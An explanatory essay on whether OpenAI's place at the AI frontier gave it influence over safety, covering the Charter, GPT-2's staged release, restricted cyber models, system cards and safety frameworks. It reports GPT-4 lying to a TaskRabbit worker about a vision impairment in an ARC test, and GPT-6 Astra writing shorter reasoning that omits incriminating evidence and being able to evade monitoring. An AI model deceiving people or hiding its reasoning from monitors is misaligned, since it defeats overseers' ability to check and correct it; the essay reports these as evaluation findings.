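# What OpenAI's place at the AI frontier has given it in influence over AI safety

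## The Charter's claim and how to test it

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and a group of researchers founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, and since 2019 the nonprofit has had a commercial arm that builds and sells its AI models. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Its 2018 Charter, a one-page statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work."

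The "Technical leadership" section of OpenAI's Charter opens with a claim about influence: "To be effective at addressing AGI's impact on society ..." On this view, people who worry about AGI cannot do enough by publishing policy research or warning the public. They have to build the most capable systems themselves, even though more capable systems are the source of the worry.

This was a forecast in 2018, and OpenAI has been at or near the cutting edge for most of the time since. It announced GPT-2, a text generator, in February 2019 and the much larger GPT-3 in 2020. ChatGPT reached the public in November 2022, and GPT-4, in March 2023, was ahead of anything a rival had released. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a "reasoning model" that works through a problem in writing before it answers. GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. In *Path to Astra*, published on the first of that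 month, OpenAI judged that the model could, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

By then OpenAI had equals. In April 2026 investors valued Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, at about as much as OpenAI. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Both companies were therefore at the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time and the companies that build them. A company can be at the frontier without having a lead, which is the time by which one developer is ahead of its nearest rival. The phrase "on the cutting edge" requires only a place at the frontier.

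### What became of the sentence

The claim has affected how OpenAI is structured. In 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect the company's charitable assets while it reorganized. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) quoted the half of the Charter's sentence about the cutting edge and left out the half about advocacy. The company then argued that donations could not pay for the computing power it needed, since GPT-3 had required over 17,000 times as much as GPT-1, released two years earlier. Without more capital, it said, far richer companies with no commitment to safe AI would overtake it. OpenAI gave this as the reason for creating its commercial arm in 2019 and for adopting a new structure in 2025. It said that many potential investors had declined to put money into the old structure, and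 that those who did invest had made structural change a condition.

Two state attorneys general then gave the Charter firmer standing. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the new public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) has to publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, agreed not to object to the reorganization on the condition that the company use those principles, according to Delaware News (2025), the state's news service. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter one of the "key concessions", according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), an analysis by critics of the original plan. But the same critics pointed out that the Charter's promises are not in the corporation's certificate of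 incorporation, where they would legally bind it.

Six months later OpenAI published a second statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which lists five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The mission is unchanged, but the statement omits the Charter's sentence about the cutting edge and any view on the worth of policy and safety advocacy. Altman wrote instead that "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone", which nearly reverses the Charter's 2018 claim that advocacy alone would not be enough.

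Other parts of the claim remain as assumptions. Altman called iterative deployment one of the most important things OpenAI had figured out. Under this strategy, the company releases successively stronger systems so that society can adapt and the company can learn. A company whose systems lag well behind everyone else's can do little of this, because society has already encountered systems as strong as the ones it releases. Altman also expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further, and such work would matter most for a company near the front. But he justified OpenAI's enormous purchases of computing power by its belief in universal prosperity and did not mention influence over how AGI turns out.

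Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, compared the Charter with the new principles for Euronews. She found that the new text puts less weight on AGI and more on spreading the technology widely, and that it has no counterpart to the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project and help it. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* makes a sharper observation, that Altman contrasted power held by a few companies with power held by the people and did not offer many competing providers as an alternative. Under that framing, OpenAI can remain a central supplier and still describe itself as a decentralizing force.

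In the same post, Altman promised to be open about when and why the company's principles change, but he gave no reason for leaving this one out. Perhaps OpenAI, with hundreds of millions of users, no longer has to explain why people afraid of AGI should try to build it, as it did to donors and recruits when it was a small nonprofit. The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, and in September Not For Private Gain (2026) still treated it as a requirement of the agreements with the two states. However, OpenAI's policy agenda from June (OpenAI, 2026) named the five newer principles as the guide to how the company builds AI and deals with governments.

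The most recent version of this idea appears in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026. There, Altman and Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and cited scientific discovery, new businesses, medical treatments and national security. They also proposed that all frontier companies accept limits on how far AI may exceed people. They now justify building AI by its benefits and don't argue for OpenAI's place at the frontier, although a proposal of that kind is interesting mostly because of who is making it.

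### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the Charter's case for staying at the cutting edge needs four things to be true.

1. Being at the frontier gives a company influence that advocacy cannot give.
2. The company uses that influence for safety.
3. What safety gains from this exceeds the cost of reaching the frontier and staying there.
4. The position lasts long enough for the company to use it.

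OpenAI stated only the first outright. It promised the second in the Charter, committing to "use any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" for the benefit of all. OpenAI's founders also foresaw some of the drawbacks, since they expected to need "substantial resources" and feared that late-stage development would become a race with no time for precautions. The Charter doesn't directly address how long a position at the frontier would last, though by promising to assist a safer project, OpenAI admitted that somebody else might get ahead.

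The case can fail on any one of the four. A company might have great influence and use it to win favorable tax treatment for data centers. It might use its influence well, but only after speeding up five competitors by two years. It might be careful and admired but lose its position before governments have passed any rules. The comparison of gains and harms is the hardest to settle, because there is no common unit for weighing a better safety report against a faster race.

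How to test the claim also depends on how literally one takes the word "must". On a strong reading, an organization cannot be effective without a place at the frontier. On a weak reading, such a place only helps. The strong reading is easy to test, because one clear case of a body that changed AI safety practice without owning a frontier model counts heavily against it. The weak reading claims less and is hard to refute, since hardly anyone doubts that a leading developer gets more attention than a small institute. But if frontier status merely helps, it is one of several ways to influence AI safety, and a company has to show that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

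The Charter's sentence makes two separate claims, that policy and safety advocacy alone are insufficient and that OpenAI must be at the frontier. The second does not follow from the first, because an organization could supplement advocacy with technical research on other companies' models, independent testing, legal powers or purchasing power. A project that aims to build AGI does need to be good at building it, but that defense of the inference is trivial. It also fits poorly with the Charter's opening, where OpenAI counted its mission as fulfilled if its work helped others build AGI.

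### A seat at the table

The first premise is a special case of what people in AI safety call the "seat at the table" argument. A fairly small number of people will make the important decisions about powerful AI, mostly executives at leading companies and the officials who deal with them. Officials take a major developer more seriously than a minor one or a campaigner, because the developer knows how the systems work and owns the models officials want to examine. It also has the money, computers and staff for safety research on a scale outsiders cannot match. And if careful people stay away, less careful people will take their place.

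The argument depends mostly on that last step, which makes building a technology one fears something like a duty rather than a contradiction. OpenAI relied on that step in 2025 when it told California that companies indifferent to safety would overtake OpenAI if it did not get new capital.

The objection is that the argument justifies racing for any company that believes it is more careful than its competitors, whether or not it is. OpenAI's founders could use it about Google, Anthropic's founders about OpenAI, and a newcomer about all of them. If five companies accept it, all five will race and believe they are right to, and each can point to the other four as proof that it can't risk stopping. A company's investors would also have liked this conclusion anyway, so its leaders' sincere belief in it is poor evidence that it is right.

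By the summer of 2026, people inside the companies were describing this trap. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) covered a statement whose signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They acknowledged that no laboratory could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had all held back. A place at the frontier helps here only if the companies that hold one can agree to slow down together.

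Defenders reasonably answer that rivals would build these systems anyway, so one more careful competitor adds little risk and may do some good. This argument weakens the more a company's entry speeds up everyone else, so it is stronger for a firm that joins late than for one whose products set the pace. It also lacks a rule for when to stop building influence and use it. Influence can always look more valuable next year, when the systems are stronger and the stakes higher, so a company that reasons this way may never use its influence.

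A company with a seat in policy discussions can also use it to lobby for its own interests. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), a survey of lobbying positions, reports that every American frontier company opposed strong regulation to some degree, and that all except Anthropic supported federal law that would override state rules even without an adequate federal substitute. This is one observer's classification, and opposing a particular bill can be compatible with caring about safety. Still, it is a reason not to count a meeting with officials as a gain for safety without knowing what the company asked for.

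### What counts as safety influence

For the Charter's claim, safety influence means a change in what other developers, governments or researchers do about AI risk that would not have happened, or not as soon, without OpenAI. OpenAI's own good conduct may be valuable, but it counts as influence only if it leads others to act differently.

Fame and access resemble influence over safety but are easier to find, and OpenAI has both. It reported more than 500 million ChatGPT users in May 2025. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that Altman addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026 and called for shared standards for frontier AI. The invitation to speak gave OpenAI only an opportunity, and the speech would amount to safety influence if it led governments to adopt standards that they would otherwise have adopted later or not at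 all.

Commercial power is different from safety influence and can even work against it. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted military use of its models, and the government labeled the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Department of War on 28 February, filling the gap, as Desmarais described. The episode bears on leverage, the ability to get rivals or governments to accept a safety measure because of one's position. A supplier's refusal has less force when the customer can turn to another supplier of similar quality, so having several companies at the frontier reduces the leverage of each.

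Four questions help to distinguish influence over safety from things that resemble it. The first is whether OpenAI started the practice, which is fairly easy to check from dates. A company that popularizes something others invented also deserves credit, but less.

The next test is whether other developers copied what OpenAI did. OpenAI set itself this standard in the Charter, where it committed to "driving the broad adoption" of safety research across the field. Similar behavior is weak evidence of copying, because competitors often respond to the same law or frightening incident. It is better evidence if a rival cites OpenAI's version, borrows its structure or admits to following it.

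The next test is whether OpenAI kept to the practice when doing so hurt its business, since almost any company will publish a safety report when it is good publicity. There is some evidence that OpenAI has accepted such setbacks. Not For Private Gain reported that Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit board's safety committee, testified in the lawsuit between Musk and Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. The group added that the public does not know when or why. OpenAI also said that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost", though that is the company's own assessment. Both cases concern OpenAI's conduct, and they would show influence on others only if they had led a competitor to accept a similar setback.

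The last question, whether it would have happened anyway, is the hardest because nobody can rerun the years from 2018. One can look for the same idea in earlier work by people outside OpenAI, or for rivals under the same pressures who did it independently. Timing also matters, because when systems improve as fast as they did in 2026, taking a precaution a year earlier may be worth a great deal even if it was bound to come.

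The proposal of 30 November is a convenient test case. OpenAI suggested measuring progress toward the limits by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. The company therefore has a good claim to have started this version, though staff at several companies were calling for a coordinated slowdown by July. A few days after the proposal, it is unknown whether others will copy it. It is also unknown what complying would require companies to give up because, as Constantin noted, Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would follow from a breach. For now, the proposal counts as an attempt to influence AI safety.

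### The same company, one year behind

The Charter's claim implies that OpenAI would be much less able to make AI safer if its best model were always a year behind those of its rivals, even if it had the same people, money, users and principles. The size of the difference would depend on the kind of influence.

Written standards would lose the least influence if a company fell behind. A company a year behind could still publish a report on a model's dangers, or rules on which capabilities call for which safeguards, and others could copy the text just as easily. Rivals might pay it less attention, but they would have no technical reason to ignore it, and a regulator looking for a template might not care where the company ranked.

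Holding back a dangerous model protects almost nobody if stronger systems are already on sale. A developer at the frontier can keep a new capability out of circulation by delaying release, but only until a rival releases something comparable, so the size of its lead limits the delay's direct effect.

Research would fall somewhere in between. Many methods for making models follow instructions can be developed on weaker systems and applied to stronger ones, but some dangers appear first in the strongest models. A company a year behind could not have found in September 2026 what OpenAI found in Astra. By the time its own model reached that level, other companies would have had a year to release theirs.

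That is weaker support for the Charter than it appears, because OpenAI was not the only developer at the frontier. In April 2026, five months before OpenAI's judgment on Astra, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Axios credited that disclosure with pushing the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as gatekeeper of the industry. A frontier model seems to have influenced the government in a way no policy paper had, and much the same would have happened if OpenAI had been a year behind. This supports the view that some developer willing to disclose bad news should be at the frontier, but does little to show that it has to be OpenAI.

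If OpenAI were a year behind the frontier, its proposals for shared restraint would probably suffer most. A company at the front that offers to limit itself is offering something its rivals want, while the same offer from a company in fourth place looks like a request for the leaders to wait. Even a company level with its rivals cannot impose limits on them and has to persuade them.

The thought experiment artificially favors skeptics of the Charter because it holds money and staff fixed, while OpenAI told California that these depend on keeping up. Investors might not finance a company that is always a year behind, and its best researchers might leave for the leading companies, taking the safety research with them. But a slower OpenAI would also have given its competitors less reason to hurry. If ChatGPT had arrived a year after a rival's chatbot instead of before it, some other company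 would have set the pace, or the whole field might have moved more slowly. Any estimate of how much OpenAI's place at the frontier has harmed safety depends largely on which of these one believes.

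## Staged release of models

In 2019 AI researchers usually published new language models in full, including the weights, which are the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone who had the weights could run the model without asking its makers. OpenAI departed from this practice with GPT-2 and tried to persuade other developers to do the same. This was an early attempt by the company to influence how others handle risk, and its staff documented it in detail.

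### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It built the model in four sizes, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and the larger versions generally wrote more coherent prose. *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) announced that OpenAI would release only the smallest. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing.

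OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could build the model themselves, but believed that withholding it would limit how many organizations did so at first and give the field time to talk.

OpenAI introduced the idea of a "staged release" in May, when it released the 355-million-parameter version and shared the two larger ones with selected partners. The term meant publishing a family of models gradually and checking the effects after each step. MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of the company's stance. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on the episode, reads as though the company had chosen a staged process in February, which makes the process look more planned than it was.

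Between releases, the team looked for misuse. It sorted possible attackers into three tiers by skill and resources, and monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people discussing misuse of GPT-2, but no sign that they were writing code to do it, and most seemed to lack the skill. The team attributed this interest to press coverage of the February announcement, so OpenAI's warning had attracted some of the people OpenAI was worried about. The team acknowledged that state-backed groups were much harder to observe.

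Four universities and research centers studied the larger models under agreements with OpenAI. Readers surveyed by Cornell researchers rated the credibility of GPT-2's text at 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI treated the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. However, researchers at the Middlebury Institute adapted GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies, and OpenAI's best detector caught about 95 percent of the largest model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

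OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model on 5 November (The Next Web, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?*, 2019). By then other developers had published larger language models. OpenAI said it was finishing the process mainly to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

### The replication at Brown

Those other developers included Gokaslan and Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modeling. In August, they and their colleagues published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version with its weights, described in *OpenGPT-2*, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. They adapted the code of GROVER, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, and rebuilt OpenAI's training data by collecting web pages that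 Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Training took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided. Their model came close to GPT-2's performance on most of the datasets they tested.

They said they built it because of OpenAI's refusal. They also argued that delaying a model's release works as a security strategy only if the model is hard to reproduce, and that two beginners had just shown OpenAI's wasn't. In 2023, people were still downloading their dataset nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

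By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich who had also replicated it, announced that he would publish his version but changed his mind after talking with other researchers. The full model stayed out of circulation for the first six months partly because people who could have released something like it agreed not to.

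Solaiman and colleagues also concluded that once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released smaller versions, motivated people could reproduce the larger ones whatever the company did. Holding a model back therefore works only while nobody else is able and willing to build it, which in this case lasted about half a year. It is hard to tell what the delay achieved. It allowed time for research on detection and for discussions about publication, but monitoring found so little misuse that there is no good evidence the delay prevented harm. That could mean the model was never very dangerous, or that the people best able to misuse it were not posting on public forums.

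### From published weights to rented access

In June 2020, with GPT-3, OpenAI stopped releasing weights in stages and kept them on its own servers. Developers applied for access, joined a waiting list and sent text to the model over the internet through an API. OpenAI could reject an application, watch for abuse and cut off a customer, none of which is possible once people have downloaded a model. It could also charge for access, and it said the income would pay for its research. The waiting list ended in November 2021.

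The GPT-2 report (Solaiman et al., November 2019) warned that someone would eventually have a reason to build a public interface for producing synthetic text at scale, and that an easy interface would help unskilled attackers. Seven months later OpenAI built such an interface itself and reviewed the people who applied to use it. The review was a sensible response to the danger, but from then on controlling access was both the company's safety measure and its business model, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI kept the weights private for safety or for profit.

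In June 2022 OpenAI published guidelines for deploying language models with two smaller competitors, Cohere of Canada and AI21 Labs of Israel. The three companies recommended that developers prohibit misuse and enforce the ban, reduce unintentional harm, document known weaknesses and work with outside stakeholders. Their enforcement methods included approving applications in advance, filtering content, limiting how fast customers can use a model and monitoring for unusual activity. They did not recommend delaying the release of models. Anthropic and Google Cloud welcomed the effort. The guidelines are one of the clearer cases of OpenAI getting rivals to endorse a safety practice, although all three companies already sold access through APIs and gave up little by agreeing.

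They also could not stop developers who preferred to publish weights. Leahy, who had held back his GPT-2 in 2019, helped found EleutherAI in 2020, a volunteer group that set out to build an open counterpart to GPT-3. Hugging Face, which had declined to release a large model in 2019, later coordinated the project behind BLOOM, an open model about the size of GPT-3. BLOOM came out in July 2022, two years after OpenAI's model. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone leaked them within about a week, and Meta released the next version openly. Solaiman and colleagues had foreseen this problem too, noting that each additional partner makes a leak more likely. OpenAI returned to publishing weights in August 2025 with two models called gpt-oss.

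### From GPT-2 to iterative deployment

In April 2026 Altman called OpenAI's nervousness about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", but said it had led the company to discover iterative deployment.

The fullest early account of that strategy is a 2023 statement of OpenAI's plans for AGI. The company argued that gradual release gives society time to adapt and, in a field where most expert predictions have been wrong, means that nobody has to get everything right on the first attempt. OpenAI said it would change its approach significantly if the harms of deployment came to outweigh the benefits, but it did not say how it would judge when that had happened. It listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among those harms.

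Iterative deployment is a looser rule than the one OpenAI applied to GPT-2. In 2019 all four models already existed, so partners could study the largest while the public had only a small one, and their findings could affect whether OpenAI released the next one. Under iterative deployment, each stage is a new generation of model, and the public's use of it is a main source of evidence about its dangers. The size of each step also depends on how much models improve between releases, which depends partly on how fast competitors are moving. The newer approach is stricter in one respect, because a company that keeps the weights can add safeguards or withdraw a model, while OpenAI could not have recalled GPT-2 after releasing its weights.

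Altman's verdict also seems too harsh on his own company. In the same post, he wrote that OpenAI should err on the side of caution under uncertainty and loosen constraints with more evidence. That fairly describes how it handled GPT-2. Nobody knew in February 2019 how people would use the model, and OpenAI relaxed its restrictions as the evidence came in.

### Restricted models in 2026

The worry about GPT-2 was speculative, but by 2026 frontier models could find and exploit flaws in real software, and both leading American developers were giving some users more access than others. OpenAI began in February with a pilot, described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), that refused fewer requests from security workers who proved their identity. In April it extended the program to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the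 next era of cyber defense* (2026), and offered vetted organizations a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the levels of access differed in May. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an attack for a publicly known flaw and offered defensive help instead. For a verified defender, the same model wrote and documented the attack code but would not aim it at a live address. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, reserved for a smaller group, would do that. At this point the restricted model mainly refused fewer requests than the public one and was not much more capable.

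That changed with GPT-6 Cyber in November. It wrote working exploits for 948 of 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). OpenAI rated the model's hacking ability "Critical" and released it first to a select group within Daybreak Red, the upper tier of its program for defenders. The fear was that attackers could use it to make their attacks much more powerful, according to Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026). OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Cyber, at the start of December, again limiting early access to eligible customers, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI发布GPT-6.2 Cyber，瞄准网络安全市场* (2026).

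Anthropic divided access differently, by offering one model as both Mythos and Fable, with different safeguards. It kept Mythos from the public in April. In June it released Fable, which brought Mythos's capabilities to ordinary users, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the access rules for the November versions. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

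Within three days of Fable's launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, and the company had to disable both models for everyone. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood the concern to be a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The Brown students made much the same argument in 2019.

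OpenAI had made a version of this argument in its cybersecurity plan that April. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that the company opposed limiting such systems to a small group of approved partners and wanted to equip trusted defenders faster than attackers could adapt. By November, however, it was starting with a small group itself, as a first step. Its aim was more modest than in 2019. OpenAI expected many developers to have comparable models soon, some with open weights, so it restricted access to give defenders a head start.

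Some of this does come from the GPT-2 release. Solaiman and colleagues found it slow to negotiate a separate agreement with each partner, and suggested vetting people once and then giving them access to several models on the same terms. OpenAI's program for defenders works much like that, and the company named iterative deployment as one of its principles. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the February 2019 announcement, later helped found Anthropic.

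But shared staff is weak evidence that one policy caused the other. Security researchers had a much older custom of their own, telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public, and a company whose model can break into widely used software has an obvious reason to limit who gets it. Anthropic would probably have restricted Mythos even if OpenAI had released all of GPT-2 at once.

### How much OpenAI changed

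OpenAI arguably started staged release for language models. It did not invent the underlying idea, and its first announcement cited biotechnology and cybersecurity as fields that had long debated responsible publication.

Other developers copied OpenAI's staged release, mostly in 2019. By OpenAI's account, the GROVER team explicitly adopted a similar approach. AI21 Labs limited a release to the size of models already public, and Salesforce published a large model in full but added an analysis of its social effects. These are specific acts that can be checked, which makes them better evidence of OpenAI's influence than general praise. But the restraint didn't last, as Hugging Face's later work on BLOOM shows.

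Staged release hurt OpenAI's own interests in some years but not others. In 2019 it had no product to lose sales on, but its reputation suffered. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported that academic language researchers were largely hostile and that some accused the company of seeking publicity. The digital rights group EFF criticized it for hinting at dangers without backing them up. With GPT-3, the restrictions suited the business. The best evidence of a sacrifice comes from 2026, when OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because of its hacking abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported. That delay lasted only weeks, but OpenAI later shelved the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

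Staged release would probably have arisen without OpenAI, though later. By starting early, OpenAI gave the field a vocabulary, a template for sharing models with researchers and a worked example, at a time when mistakes had minor consequences. This influence was modest, and it depended on OpenAI being at the frontier, since withholding a model matters only if others want it.

The clearest gains for safety came in 2026, from using a short head start to repair software. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and its developer, Mozilla, began fixing them soon after OpenAI reported them. Such repairs stay useful after rivals catch up, unlike the delay of GPT-2, which lost most of its effect once the Brown students published. But Anthropic's Mythos had already helped Mozilla find and patch 271 Firefox vulnerabilities that spring, according to Claw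 Times, so this benefit did not depend on OpenAI being in the lead.

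## System cards and published safety frameworks

OpenAI and its competitors publish two kinds of document that disclose what they knew about a model when they decided to release it. Outsiders learn little about this from staged release, which controls who can use a model. A system card reports a particular model's risks, test results and safeguards. A safety framework covers all of a developer's models and sets out in advance which capabilities will trigger which safeguards. Both began as voluntary practices and are now partly required by law, so they are more likely than staged release to be a lasting change in how the industry behaves.

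### The GPT-4 card

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* came out with the model in March 2023 and covered twelve risk areas. They included false statements, bias, privacy, weapons, cyberattacks and "acceleration", the danger that the release itself would intensify the race to build AI. In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe the model, and more than 50 took part. OpenAI acknowledged that most had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its way of finding them probably favored risks that academics and AI companies already worried about.

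The experts worked partly with an early version of GPT-4 that had few safeguards, and OpenAI published some of that version's answers next to those of the version it launched. It said it had picked these examples by hand. Its main percentages compared GPT-4 with the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely to respond to requests for forbidden content, and it followed OpenAI's policies on sensitive subjects such as medical advice 29 percent more often. Readers could see that GPT-4 behaved better than GPT-3.5, but not how much of the improvement came from the safeguards.

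The best-known test came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers, acquire money and avoid being shut down, and found that it could not. In one task, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. ARC did not have the final version of GPT-4 and could not further train the version it tested for the task. OpenAI disclosed both limits and wrote that a reliable judgment would need more experiments, but released GPT-4 without waiting for them.

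Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI hired forecasters with good track records to predict how different ways of releasing it would affect the race among AI developers. They expected that delaying the release by another six months would slow the race, as would quieter publicity. OpenAI, which had already spent six months on safety work, released the model without the further delay and published the forecasts the same day, in the system card's section on acceleration.

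By 2023, OpenAI was disclosing much more about its models' dangers than it had with GPT-2 four years earlier, but much less about how it built them. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it withheld the model's size, hardware, data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape" as well as safety.

### The GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is far more detailed. Its section on severe risks follows OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, "High" in biology and chemistry, and below "High" in AI self-improvement, which covers the skills needed for AI research. Other sections deal with health advice, teenage users, deception and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

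Several outside organizations tested Astra. Irregular, a security company, set it 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, first ran Astra without OpenAI's filters to measure what it could do, and the model got the highest score SecureBio had yet recorded on a test of virology skills. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse and answered 95.3 percent of the harmless ones. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but had too little time to test how it behaved when working as an agent.

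The effect of safeguards is easier to see here than in the GPT-4 card. Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to write a working demonstration of an attack in the version for ordinary users, and 92 percent under Daybreak Blue, the access level for vetted defenders.

OpenAI also reported results that reflected badly on its model. Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor because it often wrote shorter reasoning that left out incriminating evidence. It was also much better at controlling its written reasoning. When users told it how to shape that reasoning, for instance by avoiding certain words, it complied 60.9 percent of the time on passages of moderate length, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company included the decline in monitorability in *Safety overview* (2026), the short summary for people who won't read the full card. OpenAI also keeps a public log of corrections.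 Within three weeks it had revised health scores that came from a misconfigured test and added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not prove a model reliable.

### Where system cards came from

The format for system cards came from outside OpenAI. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers publish a short standard document with each model, so that buyers and regulators could compare models on fairness as well as accuracy. Much of the proposal concerned whether a model worked equally well for different groups of people.

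The name "system card" came from Meta. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) argued for documenting whole systems, including how their parts interact and what data they use. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) introduced a first example, which explained how Instagram ranks posts in a user's feed. OpenAI used the name in April 2022 for its document on the image generator DALL·E 2, and it credited both Google's and Meta's ideas in a footnote to the GPT-4 card.

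The earlier cards dealt mainly with fairness and with explaining products to users. OpenAI's GPT-4 card added the question of whether a general-purpose model could escape its developer's control or help someone build a weapon, and it reported outsiders' attempts to find out. Many people read the card closely because GPT-4 was ahead of every other public model. This is probably the clearest case of OpenAI's position helping it set an example.

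Anthropic published a model card for Claude 2 in July 2023 and the *Claude 3 Model Card* in March 2024. From 2025 it called these documents system cards, as OpenAI did. This suggests some borrowing from OpenAI, although Meta had coined the term. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a separate report on how its safety framework applied to Gemini 3 Pro.

Other developers have adopted the practice of publishing model cards, but not always the safety evaluations that OpenAI contributed to them. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared documents from Google, xAI, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that OpenAI's for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety evaluations. It also examined 100 model cards from across the field. More than 90 percent covered the usual technical topics, but many of the topics most important to safety appeared in fewer than half.

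### The first safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Anthropic developed the policy with METR, and later that month METR proposed that other companies write similar ones. Anthropic modeled the policy on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Once a model's capabilities reach a new level, the company has to meet stricter security and deployment standards.

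OpenAI announced in October that it was working on a policy of its own, and published the first version of the Preparedness Framework on 18 December. Under the framework, OpenAI scored models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It could release a model only if the model scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and could continue developing it only if it scored high or lower. The second version, from April 2025, removed persuasion and kept only two levels, high and critical. A model with high capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with critical capability needs them during development as well.

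Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, a few days before sixteen companies, including OpenAI, promised at a summit in Seoul to do the same. Twelve companies had frameworks by December 2025.

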